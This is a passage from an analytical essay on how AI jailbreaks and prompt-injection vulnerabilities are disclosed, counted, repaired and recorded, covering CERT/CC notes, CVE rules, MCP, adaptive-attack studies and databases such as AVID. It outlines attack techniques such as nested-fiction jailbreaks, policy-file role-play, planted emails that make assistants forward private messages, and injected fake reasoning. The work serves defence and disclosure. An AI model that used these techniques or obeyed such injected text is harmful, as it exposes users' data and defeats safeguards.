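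Those models are now several generations old, and attacks seem to transfer less consistently between current models. In the 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues, randomly built jailbreaks were universal less than a third as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro as on Grok 4.5, and never on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So most of the jailbreaks that were universal on Grok were not universal on Gemini. The agent-hijacking competition that CAISI helped analyse is weaker evidence of transfer, because different prompts may have defeated different models.

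Products can also fail together because they contain the same part. Microsoft 365 Copilot has relied on an OpenAI model, and the programming tools Cursor and Windsurf both build on Microsoft's editor VS Code. Companies that follow the same protocol specification may also all make the same mistake. A shared component or protocol usually has a maintainer who could change it once for everybody, but nobody maintains the web text and training methods that several models have in common.

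### One note for many vendors

In CERT/CC's note VU#667211, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), Cullen numbers the two jailbreaks separately. The first, "Inception", places one fictional scenario inside another. In the second, the attacker asks the model how it should not reply, then switches between forbidden questions and ordinary ones. CERT/CC lists eight services as affected by the first jailbreak and seven, all but Meta's, as affected by the second.

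Almost identical wording worked on all the services, which CERT/CC takes as a sign of a systemic weakness. It rates the jailbreaks as low in severity on their own but argues that their systemic nature heightens the risk. A record about a single product could easily leave out that added risk. However, the number of affected services may matter more for repair than for harm, because no vendor can remove the problem by fixing its own model, while someone who wants a forbidden answer needs only one chatbot that will give it.

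CERT/CC has status entries for seven vendors and reports receiving no statement from six of them. The exception is DeepSeek, which explained that the model had invented the "internal parameters" and "system prompt" in the example and that they were not leaked information. Yet according to the note's solutions section, various vendors provided statements and altered their services. Perhaps some replied privately, but a reader can't tell which services changed. Microsoft's Copilot is on both lists of affected services, but Microsoft has no status entry.

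The machine-readable version of Cullen's note is even less informative. Its two vulnerability entries share the identifier VU#667211, and neither has a CVE ID. The format supports only "known affected" and "known not affected", so vendors with unknown status are left out. The only product left is DeepSeek's, listed as not affected by the first jailbreak, so a program that relied on these status fields would find no affected product.

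It seems plausible that a company feels more pressure to answer when a note is about its product alone. An earlier note by Cullen concerned a ChatGPT jailbreak reported by Dave Kuszmar, who also reported Inception. CERT/CC notified OpenAI in December 2024, and the note includes a statement from OpenAI and says the company mitigated the problem. This is only one comparison, though, and the note still lists OpenAI's formal status as "unknown".

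### One CVE ID for each product

Over six months, Ari Marzouk found more than 30 vulnerabilities in AI-assisted integrated development environments (IDEs), the programs in which people write software. His findings, called IDEsaster, cover products such as Cursor, Windsurf, GitHub Copilot and Cline. When The Hacker News (2025) reported them in December, 24 of the vulnerabilities had CVE IDs. The attacks combine prompt injection with legitimate IDE features to steal data or run code. Marzouk was most surprised that several attack chains affected every AI IDE he tested.

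As with Anthropic's Git server, separate IDs are useful because users install these tools and can check their own versions. Separate IDs also avoid the disagreement over jailbreaks, because stolen data and unwanted code are clear security impacts. But someone reading one of the 24 records may not learn that the same chain works elsewhere, and a company whose IDE Marzouk didn't test has no record to prompt it to check for the chain.

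The number of IDs also depends on where the faulty code is. If an attack used a feature that Cursor and Windsurf both inherited unchanged from VS Code, and the fault were in that feature, the CVE rules would require one shared ID. If the fault were in how each company connected its own agent to the feature, there should be two IDs. The feature may have been harmless before the agent was added, which supports assigning two. Either way, the 24 IDs are a count of affected implementations, and Marzouk may have needed far fewer ideas to find the vulnerabilities.

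### A named technique without an identifier

In April 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer published a jailbreak technique called Policy Puppetry. The attacker combines role-play with a request written like a policy or configuration file, which a model may treat as instructions from its developer. HiddenLayer reported that a single template worked, with little or no change, on models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers.

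Defenders can search for a name like this, and testers can add the technique to their collections without waiting for a vendor to agree that it is a vulnerability. A name may also be all that a finder can get, since OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its CVE assignments. But a name doesn't include a list of affected versions, and vendors don't have to say whether they have responded. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, also decided for itself what counts as Policy Puppetry. Inception and Policy Puppetry both rely partly on fiction, and nobody is responsible for deciding how much they overlap.

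If the researcher's 40 prompts went to CERT/CC, a similar note would have three entries, each with a status for four vendors. If uncertain CNAs followed the CVE Program's defaults, they would assign five IDs, one for each model. Naming the three techniques would credit her ideas without making anyone responsible for them. For jailbreaks, the CERT/CC layout seems the best of these because it keeps each technique together and still gives every vendor an item to answer. But vendors can leave their entries blank, as six of the seven did.

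### The dispute over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that Anthropic created in late 2024 for connecting models to tools. The tool runs as a *server*, a program that the AI application communicates with. With the STDIO option, the application starts the server as a process on its own machine. The official software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building on MCP, start the server by running the command that the application gives them.

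This is dangerous when an outsider can choose the command. Suppose a company puts an AI application online with a settings page for adding tools. If the application passes whatever a visitor types there to the SDK, the visitor can run commands on the company's machine. Only some of the affected applications required a login.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* (2026) places the root cause in MCP itself. OX, a security company, calls it an architectural decision present in the official SDKs for every supported programming language, so developers who build on MCP inherit the exposure without knowing it. OX ran commands on six live platforms and estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable. The figure of 150 million downloads is a weaker measure of risk, because a developer who downloads an SDK and always starts the same trusted server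 does not have this vulnerability.

OX repeatedly asked Anthropic to change the protocol, and Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". OX also says Anthropic considers STDIO a secure default and developers responsible for checking their inputs. According to a reposted copy of VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, only the word "expected" comes from Anthropic on the record, and the company did not answer a request for comment. After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to its security guidance that developers should use STDIO adapters with caution, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*.

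Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* excludes reports in which the application and the server can only crash or stall each other, because a malicious server can already run code once somebody has started it, and the STDIO connection is "not a sandbox". This exclusion doesn't cover OX's complaint, in which the attacker is an outsider who decides what the application will start.

Other maintainers gave similar answers. LangChain, which makes a popular toolkit for AI applications, said that application developers must check untrusted input. FastMCP said that STDIO starts processes by design. OX names 13 projects, including some from Amazon and NVIDIA, that dismissed its findings as expected behaviour. Some replied that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox can protect other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still mine cryptocurrency on the machine or use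 it as a proxy.

### How many vulnerabilities did OX find?

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* supports several counts:

| What to count | Count |
|---|---|
| The design decision in MCP | 1 |
| Families of exploit | 4 |
| Products with their own entry as vulnerable | 17 |
| Those products with a CVE ID | 12 |
| CVE IDs, including five from other researchers' reports of the same core issue | 17 |

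The four families aren't a stable unit, because the advisory and OX's summary article define the fourth differently. In the advisory, it consists of products that hide the STDIO option from the settings page but still accept it over the network, whereas in the article it is the distribution of malicious servers through marketplaces. The article also announces ten CVE IDs but lists only nine, because it gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same ID, while the advisory gives Jaaz its own.

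OX found that a prompt injection could change the MCP settings in the coding assistants Windsurf, Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini-CLI and GitHub Copilot. Only Windsurf got a CVE ID from this work, because it made the change without asking the user. The others ask for at least one approval, although the user may not understand what the changed file will do. Cursor said this behaviour was by design because the user must accept the edit. Google called the problem in Gemini-CLI a known issue but planned no fix in the near term.

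Forkast later counted more than 40 CVE IDs across MCP's official SDKs and attributed them to deliberate design choices. That count is hard to combine with OX's because OX's IDs are mostly for products built on MCP. The MCP project also accepts reports of ordinary implementation bugs in its SDKs, so an SDK's CVE ID is not necessarily evidence against the design.

### Is there a secure way to use STDIO?

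Under the CVE rule on shared functionality, the count depends on whether the functionality can be used securely, and STDIO clearly can. In OX's own technical examples, as summarised by Penligent, the intended use starts a server with a fixed command, while the unsafe use passes in a command from the user. OX also advises developers to block user input at this point or let it select only from preset, trusted commands. LiteLLM, one of the affected products, has released a fixed version although the protocol hasn't changed.

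So the rule supports assigning one ID to each known vulnerable implementation and none to MCP, as happened. A CNA that doubted whether a secure way existed should have reached the same result. Only a finding that no secure way existed would have merged the IDs into one. If the CNAs had fully accepted OX's strongest claim, that everybody who builds on MCP inherits the flaw, OX would therefore have lost most of its CVE IDs.

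The rule determines how many IDs to issue, but not whether Anthropic should change MCP. Programming languages have long had functions that run commands, and when an application passes untrusted text to one, people normally blame the application. But database makers also gave programmers parameterised queries, which made it easy to handle untrusted text safely, and OX wants something similar for MCP. TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* points out that many of the developers who now have to check these inputs are not security engineers. OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan told TechTalks that a redesign could let developers choose which functions are available without making MCP less useful.

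OX suggests two changes to the SDKs. The first is an allowlist of permitted commands. Upsonic and Flowise already had allowlists, and OX got past both by using the options of a permitted command, which is evidence against relying on this approach. It also supports what VentureBeat describes as Anthropic's strongest objection, that cleaning the input might only move the attack one layer down. The second suggestion is to run only commands declared beforehand in a manifest. That looks stronger if outsiders can't edit the manifest, but it would restrict applications that deliberately let users add arbitrary tools.

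The CVE Program's procedure can also leave a disagreement like this unresolved. If a vendor that is a CNA learns of a vulnerability in something its product depends on, it must notify the upstream supplier and, if that supplier is also a CNA, let it decide first whether to assign an ID. An application maker that blames MCP would therefore refer the matter to a project whose creator has already called the behaviour expected. An ID on the application is more useful to customers because it identifies something they can update.

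### Notifying many vendors

A finder with a transferable attack may have to repeat the whole disclosure for each vendor. OX made more than 30 disclosures for its MCP research. More than a third of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had no reporting channel. If the researcher had picked her four vendors at random from that sample, there would be about a 16% chance that all four had one. Her chances are probably better, because large model developers usually have a reporting channel.

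A reporting channel doesn't guarantee a response either. Boucher and colleagues found that commercial language systems from several companies were vulnerable to imperceptible encodings, which are characters that change what a program reads but not what a person sees. A single such character could be enough for the attack to work. Piao and colleagues report that Boucher's team received little response and that most of the providers did not fix the problem at the time. Every provider faced the same attack, but each could decide separately that it wasn't urgent.

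Using a coordinator saves the finder some of this work but doesn't give every vendor the same notice. For VU#667211, CERT/CC notified five of the seven vendors on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond, while X had 17. Waiting longer for X would have kept users of the other services uninformed for longer, and publishing about some vendors first would have revealed an attack that still worked on the rest.

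The MCP project tries to avoid this problem within its own SDKs. When someone reports a flaw in one SDK, its maintainers check whether the others share it and coordinate so the fixes and advisories can come out together. This is easier for one project than for competing companies. A shared form such as FLARE-AI's, which can send one report to several recipients, would reduce the paperwork, but the companies would still have to agree on a release date.

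Bounty terms can also hinder reporting to other vendors. If a participant in Anthropic's confidential jailbreak bounty finds a technique that also works on OpenAI's models, she may need Anthropic's consent before she can warn OpenAI. An exception for confidential reports to other affected vendors would remove this obstacle without making the technique public.

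## What counts as fixing an AI vulnerability?

Each vendor affected by an attack has to decide when to close its own report. For the SQL bug in the online shop, the decision is easy because one code change blocks every exploit. For an AI product, the vendor can usually choose between several repairs, and the easiest ones may stop little more than the text the finder submitted.

### Five repairs for one planted email

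Take the planted email that makes an assistant forward its user's private messages to a stranger. The vendor's options, from narrowest to broadest, are roughly these:

| Repair | What can still get through | What it can close |
|---|---|---|
| Block the exact email | Any rewording | One prompt |
| Filter a pattern | Attacks the filter doesn't recognise | Part or all of one technique, in that product |
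| Retrain the model against the technique | Other techniques and unusual versions of this one | One technique, on that model |
| Remove a tool, permission or exit | Attacks that use another route | One defect in the product |
| Redesign the system so that outside text can't trigger the action | False information, and actions the design doesn't cover | The attack class, for the actions it covers |

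Blocking the exact email takes minutes and rarely affects anyone else. It is worth doing if somebody is sending that email to thousands of people, but the attacker can get past the block just by rewording the email. A developer can also try to repair a single failure inside the model. *PatchBench* (2026) collects verified jailbreak failures as targets for activation patching, which changes the values a model computes internally. It leaves out borderline answers because they make it hard to tell whether a patch has removed the behaviour. It also measures collateral damage, since even a repair aimed at one prompt can change how the model responds to others.

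A filter can be a fixed rule, such as rejecting emails with invisible characters, or a second model trained to recognise attacks. It requires some extra processing and blocks some harmless text. How much of the vulnerability it fixes depends on how well it generalises from the attacks its developer already knows.

### Rapid response from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested how much a vendor can block after seeing one example of a jailbreak strategy. For each of six strategies, they gave the defence one successful prompt, and a language model wrote about 1,000 similar prompts making other harmful requests. The researchers then trained an input filter on these prompts and on harmless ones.

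The attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% on new prompts of the same kind, and by 93.6% on variants missing from the training data. For one strategy, the training prompts used a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes and the variants used Morse code. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Across both kinds of test, the average attack success rate was about 12% without the generated prompts and 1.3% with them. Filters that looked for fixed patterns of characters also did well on familiar attacks, but much worse on the variants.

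This is good evidence that one report can help a vendor block more than one prompt. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, so no attacker studied the new filter and adjusted to it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks to evade it. They also note that rapid response depends on noticing a jailbreak quickly, and may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm.

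Anthropic later did something similar for Fable 5, with a classifier that blocks a reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is also for a known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would work against someone trying to evade it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt their attacks to each defence. The team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

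| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | About 95% or more |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Hidden checks that the attacker isn't meant to know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

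For most of the prompt injection tests, the researchers used an automated search. One language model proposed an injection, the target responded, another model scored the result, and the first model tried again. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario, but the median successful search needed between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them.

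Against MetaSecAlign, static attacks from a standard benchmark worked 2% of the time, while the adaptive search worked 96%. A vendor that retested only with the static attacks would have seen the 2% and might reasonably have considered the problem solved and closed the report.

The table makes the defences look slightly weaker than they were, because its prompt injection figures come mainly from models that were easier to attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no added defence, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues think a bigger budget would have raised these rates, but they didn't test that. Their search also received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider normally can't see.

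The filters could also interfere with ordinary tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 74% of them without a defence and only 39% with either Protect AI or PIGuard. A vendor that closed the planted-email report by adding one of these filters might break the assistant for many of its users.

Other tests show smaller effects in the same direction. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes an earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, in which adaptive attacks got past eight defences more than half the time. It argues that a detector that scores 10% better on a fixed benchmark is typically no harder to evade. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed and adaptive attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B. Averaged across defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive attacks 41.8%.

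The best counterexample is in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026). The paper's strongest automated attack succeeded against GPT-5 only about 5% of the time, and attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5. An attacker may therefore need many queries to the real target, which gives the vendor a chance to notice the attack.

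### Retraining against an attacker that keeps learning

Training on a fixed collection of attacks is the weakest form of retraining. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image recognition, training gave meaningful robustness only when developers generated new attacks during training. OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale for prompt injection.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacking model that OpenAI trained alongside several defending models. The attacker earned a reward for a valid injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. Whenever the defenders learned to resist one strategy, the attacker had to find another. The training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model, so no vendor would do it for one report, and few could afford it at all.

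OpenAI then used the attacks to train GPT-5.6. One technique plants text that imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as its own idea. GPT-5.1 resisted this technique 5.2% of the time, and GPT-5.6 resisted it 95.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests using kinds of attack and task that OpenAI had left out of training. Retraining therefore nearly stopped one technique and made others less effective without stopping them. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and the two models differ in more than this training. Wallace and colleagues consider robustness "far from solved".

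Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about its own models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 attacking agents share notes while searching for an injection that would make the target model call an unrelated tool with the right arguments. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 tries and in 66% after 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 34% and 10%, and three leading open models resisted in 1% after 320 tries.

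The attacker's skill mattered as much as the number of tries. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Argon within 150 tries, whereas Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios. Attackers also did better when they learned from experience. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted Argon's agents in 35% of scenarios when their shared list of strategies stayed empty, but in only 5% when they started with an empty list and added each success to it.

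This makes it hard to close a report permanently, because a fix that passes today may fail next year, with no change to the product, once attackers have a better model. The test leaves out part of a real defence, since the researchers switched off the protections outside the model. They also asked only for harmless actions, and a model that can be tricked into a harmless action might still refuse to steal something.

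### Removing the exit

The vendor can also accept that the email will sometimes fool the model and block the outgoing messages instead. It could make the assistant ask the user before writing to a new address, or take away its ability to send email while it reads outside text. Users then face extra clicks or a missing feature. The repair fails if the attacker finds another way to send data out, as EchoLeak's finders did when they moved from SharePoint to Teams, or if users approve every request without reading it.

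Repairs of this kind have held up better against adaptive attackers. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks that tried to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held was a check in ordinary application code that examined each answer before the user received it. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, but such a check is presumably much easier to write for a known password than for any private message in an inbox.

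Progent, a gate outside the model that restricts what an agent may do, is an intermediate case. Its developers built adaptive attacks against the part that updates its rules and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). These low rates are encouraging, but the gate still depends partly on a language model because that model can update the gate's rules.

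### Separating instructions from data

The broadest repair is to redesign the assistant so that nothing in the email can add a step to its plan. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, does this with two language models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. The second reads the email but can't use any tools. An ordinary program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

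If the user asks for a summary of new mail, the plan might be to fetch the emails, summarise them and display the result. An instruction planted in an email to forward messages does not affect this plan, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the emails. The attacker could still try to corrupt the data, for example by changing an address the user wants to write to. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026), and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call.

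*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, the test framework CAISI also used, with comparable task performance. Nasr and colleagues left designs like this out of their tests because most of their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail. They also argue that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. The loss of usefulness probably depends on the task, which would explain the disagreement. An assistant can plan a summary in advance, but it can't plan ahead if the user asks it to deal with whatever an email requests. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

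A planted email could still make the second model write a false summary. So the vendor could close the report about forwarded messages, but not every report about prompt injection in that assistant.

### A retest with three results

Suppose the vendor chooses a filter and tells the finder that the problem is fixed. She repeats her 20 original trials. She also has pre-repair results for 20 paraphrases, each tried once, and for 20 trials of a different technique with the same goal. A trial succeeds if a private message reaches the outside address.

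| Test | Before | After | What the vendor can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | It has blocked this email |
| Paraphrases | 17 of 20 | 11 of 20 | It may have weakened the technique |
| Different technique | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | Nothing |

Chance can't plausibly explain the first result, a fall from 18 to 0, although 20 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%. The second result is much less clear. If the filter had no effect on paraphrases, chance alone would produce a drop this large about 4% of the time. Even if the drop is real, an attacker who tries three paraphrases at the new rate has about a 91% chance of at least one success, assuming the tries are independent.

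The vendor can therefore say it has fixed the prompt, but not the technique, and certainly not the vulnerability. If it rewarded the finder for reporting "an email that makes the assistant forward private messages", it should keep that report open.

Suppose the vendor also blocks all mail to new addresses. The model might obey the original email 0 times, the paraphrases 11 times and the other technique 16 times, as before, but no message would arrive in any of the 60 trials. If the finder's code inspection or the vendor's documentation confirmed that the block covers every way of sending mail, the vendor could fairly call the forwarding defect fixed, even though the model is no harder to trick. The success criterion therefore has to match the harm in the report.

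### Silent changes and attacks that come back

Vendors can make most of these repairs on their own servers without telling anyone. They have a fair reason to keep a filter's details secret, since attackers would use them. But without notice, customers can't tell when they were exposed, and the finder can't tell a repair from an unrelated change. A vendor could publish the date, the affected product, the type of repair and the retest results without revealing how the filter works.

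A later update can also undo a repair. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls this "model safety regression" and describes several ways it can happen. Training a model for a narrow task may change what it refuses elsewhere. Combining adapters, which are small sets of added weights, can invalidate the safety tests developers ran on each one separately. A patch meant to make a model forget something may only hide the behaviour until someone rephrases the request or trains the model further, much as ChatGPT's memorised text survived its chat training.

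The well-tried way to check a fix in ordinary software is to keep the old exploits and run them again. *P2Patch* (2026), a system for repairing code, tests each revision of a patch against the original exploit and the newest bypass. At the end, it replays the earlier bypasses and rejects the patch if any of them still works. It also rejects patches that break working features.

Before each new model or filter goes live, AI vendors could likewise rerun every attack they have accepted. They would need to run each attack many times, and passing would show only that the old attacks have not returned, because stored attacks are the kind of test that made MetaSecAlign look safe.

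A finder who wants to verify a repair from outside can do several things, within the programme's rules:

- Ask the vendor for the date of the repair and the product version it covers.
- Repeat the original test under the same conditions, using a second account in case the vendor has only restricted the first.
- Write new paraphrases after the repair, and try at least one different technique.
- Test every route to the product, since a website and a programming interface may have different filters.
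- Check that the assistant still does the harmless version of the task. If it can't send any email at all, zero successes may only mean that the tool is broken.

She should also be careful about comparing rates from different groups of attackers. In one scenario of the competition run by Nasr and colleagues, 9.3% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without the PromptGuard filter, and 23.8% succeeded with it. Participants differ in skill and effort, and they may have submitted better attempts in the second case. The filter itself probably didn't help them.

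### Does a lower rate close a report?

Nasr and colleagues take the strictest position. They hold that a defence can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack defeats it, even if the attack takes a day of computing on rented hardware. This is the normal standard in computer security, and it makes sense for an injection that steals password-reset codes. If it were applied to every report, though, almost no repair to a model would ever count as finished. A vendor that cut an attack's success rate from 90% to 1% would still have an open report, just as if it had done nothing.

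A vendor could instead close a report once the attack's success rate falls below a fixed threshold. OpenAI's 50% rule covers only the acceptance of certain reports. It would be a poor standard for closing them, because the paraphrases in the retest succeeded 11 times out of 20, and two fewer successes would close a report about an attack that still worked nearly half the time.

A third approach treats the remaining rate as a risk to manage. Peng and colleagues advocate watching for new attacks and responding quickly, which works best when each failure does little harm. Kurakin and colleagues recommend several layers of defence because hardening the model may not be enough. Even Nasr and colleagues see practical value in filters that stop unsophisticated attackers.

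The third approach seems the most realistic for repairs to models and filters, provided the vendor doesn't call the result "fixed". It would be more accurate to call it "mitigated" and report the attack's remaining success rate, the number of tries, the strength of the attacker and the date of the test. The vendor could then reopen the report if a better attacker or a new model raises the rate again. The CVE rules allow this, since a CNA may keep the old ID or assign a new one when a fix is incomplete.

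"Fixed" would then apply only when the vendor has removed the harmful action or put a reliable check in front of it. The finder shouldn't have to wait for that to get paid, because she doesn't control which repair the vendor chooses.

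## How do databases separate reports from vulnerabilities?

A retest result such as "0 of 20" is most useful later if the database stores it separately from opinions about the cause. A report is a dated observation, for example that Ana's jailbreak worked 14 times out of 20 on model A on 3 March. Unless she made a mistake, later findings won't make this untrue. A vulnerability is a claim that several observations have the same cause, and better evidence can overturn it. If the database has separate records for the two, people can correct the claim without changing the observations.

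### One record for both

Suppose a database has only one kind of record, and Ana's jailbreak is entry 12. In April, Ben tries the same technique on model A, and it works only twice in 20 tries, perhaps because the vendor has changed a filter. If the curator replaces Ana's result with Ben's, nobody can see that the rate fell. If the curator creates entry 13, the database appears to contain two vulnerabilities. Adding Ben's result to the text of entry 12 works well enough until somebody discovers that Ben's prompt succeeded for a different reason. The entry then contains evidence for two vulnerabilities under one date and one finder's name, and someone has to separate it by hand.

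Some older entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) record single events as vulnerabilities. One describes a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray, and another describes a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona. If a second car crashed for the same reason, the curator would have to retitle the first record or add another.

### AVID's two kinds of record

AVID separates claims from observations by defining a vulnerability as a recurring failure mode and a report as one concrete occurrence with supporting evidence. AVID's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* counts unintentional problems as failures, such as demographic bias in a dataset, as well as flaws that an attacker can exploit.

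The two kinds of record share most of their fields, according to AVID's *auxiliary classes*:

- a description and the type of problem
- the developer, the deployer and the affected dataset, model or system
- references
- the record's place in AVID's taxonomy
- credit to the finder

Only a report can have metrics, which are numerical results and any test of whether a result is risky enough to flag. AVID's *Base Classes* sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "Issue" rests on one or a few samples, and an "Advisory" on several incidents. A "Measurement" adds data and a metric, and a "Detection" is a Measurement that a threshold or statistical test marks as critical. Ana's 14 out of 20 would be a Measurement. No main field is specifically for the model's settings or the number of trials, so she would probably have to put those in the description.

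One vulnerability can have several reports. AVID illustrates this with AVID-2022-V001, gender bias in the language model bert-base-uncased, and two reports that measure the bias in different contexts. But on AVID's public list, the second report is about another model, xlm-roberta-base, whose bias has its own vulnerability entry. A user who relied on the documented link would attribute xlm-roberta-base's result to bert-base-uncased.

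AVID's volunteers decide how to group reports. According to AVID's *Community* page, they review each submission and integrate it into a new or existing vulnerability, but the page doesn't give a test for choosing between the two. Contributors can also propose reports or vulnerabilities directly on GitHub. AVID's software makes it easier to create a new vulnerability than to expand an existing one, because the "ingest" function described in AVID's *Datamodels* can turn a report into a new vulnerability but can't yet add a report to an existing one. Some reports and vulnerabilities seem to correspond one to one. For example, "ChatGPT fails to follow lexical constraints" is the title of both a report and a vulnerability from 2023.

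### Forty vulnerabilities and then a pause

AVID launched with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities in AVID, all from 2022 and 2023, and only 10 visible reports. Most of the vulnerabilities therefore can't have had their own report.

The proportions have since reversed. In *What's New in AVID*, Majumdar announced 277 new reports and said that AVID was pausing new vulnerabilities because the community has not yet agreed on a definition of an AI vulnerability. In March 2026, AVID's list still had no vulnerability dated later than 2023, while that year's report numbers had reached 709. A later report is numbered 1433.

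The pause is reasonable because an observation keeps its value whatever definition people adopt. However, the number of reports means very little because AVID's reports vary in scope. When 0DIN's scans find that a jailbreak tactic works on several models, AVID usually enters one report for all of them. AVID also imports results from garak, a program that runs known attacks on a model, and garak's *report (AVID)* documents a command that converts a scan into AVID's format. These results get one report for each combination of attack and model, so a garak test that puts requests in the past tense appears separately for Kimi-K2, Mistral Small and rnj-1. AVID classes those results as Measurements, not Detections, so an entry alone is not evidence that the attack worked.

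AVID also enters CVE records as reports, although a CVE record already makes the kind of claim that a report is meant to support. Two reports about the AI agent OpenClaw have different CVE IDs but the same title, which describes a script injection in its control page. They could describe the same defect or two similar ones, or one report could have the wrong title. A curator could use a vulnerability record to state which explanation is correct.

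### Databases built around a test or an event

The LVE Project (language model vulnerabilities and exposures) organises its repository around repeatable tests. Each LVE has a folder for every affected model. The folder contains a prompt template with gaps for the finder to fill, and specifies a checker, a small program that tests whether the model's answer breaks a safety condition. Each attempt is an *instance*, which stores the finder's text, settings such as temperature, the model's answer, the time, and whether the model passed.

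In the project's own example, the system prompt contains a secret key, the user asks for the key in encrypted form, and the checker searches the answer for the key. Anyone with access to the model can repeat this test, which is a big advantage over a written description. But the checker tests only the result and the template leaves room for free text, so two quite different tricks could produce instances of the same LVE. The checker would also miss a leak if the model gave only the encrypted key, which someone who knew the cipher could decrypt. Because contributors look for inputs that make the model fail, the share of failures among the instances isn't a fair estimate of the attack's success rate.

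The main record in the AI Incident Database is an event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines a report as a source document, such as a news article, and an incident ID as the editors' account of what happened. A second article or a later lawsuit about the same event is another report on the same incident. In 2024 the database had over 750 incidents and more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Krawczyk and colleagues cite a tracker that listed 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports in March 2026, still about four reports per incident.

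AVID's documentation makes a misleading comparison between its own structure and that of the AI Incident Database. Two reports in the AI Incident Database may be two newspapers' accounts of the same crash, while two reports in AVID may be separate experiments. The number of articles about an incident reflects press interest, not how often the failure happens.

The AI Incident Database comes closest to representing a vulnerability when it links an incident to its *variants*, which are separate incidents with the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. McGregor, Paeth and Lam introduced variants in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) because some machine learning systems produce many incidents. They also proposed *issues*, for risks that have not yet led to an event, after many such submissions had piled up in the review queue. A jailbreak that nobody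 has used to do harm would be an issue.

A CVE record describes a vulnerability in a product and lists references to the evidence. For example, GCVE (2026) copies the record of a flaw in the programming assistant Aider. The record's timeline gives the date of the advisory and the dates when VulDB, which assigned the ID, created and last updated its own entry. It has no test dates, so a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn when somebody saw the flaw.

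### Three reports on two models

Chloe now tries Ana's technique on model B, from a second vendor, and it works 9 times out of 20. All three finders publish their results, and nobody has used the technique to do harm. The databases would record this as follows:

| Database | Main record | Records created | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVID as designed | Vulnerability | 3 reports, 2 vulnerabilities | Ana's and Ben's reports to model A's vulnerability, Chloe's to model B's |
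| AVID since the pause | Report | 3 reports | None |
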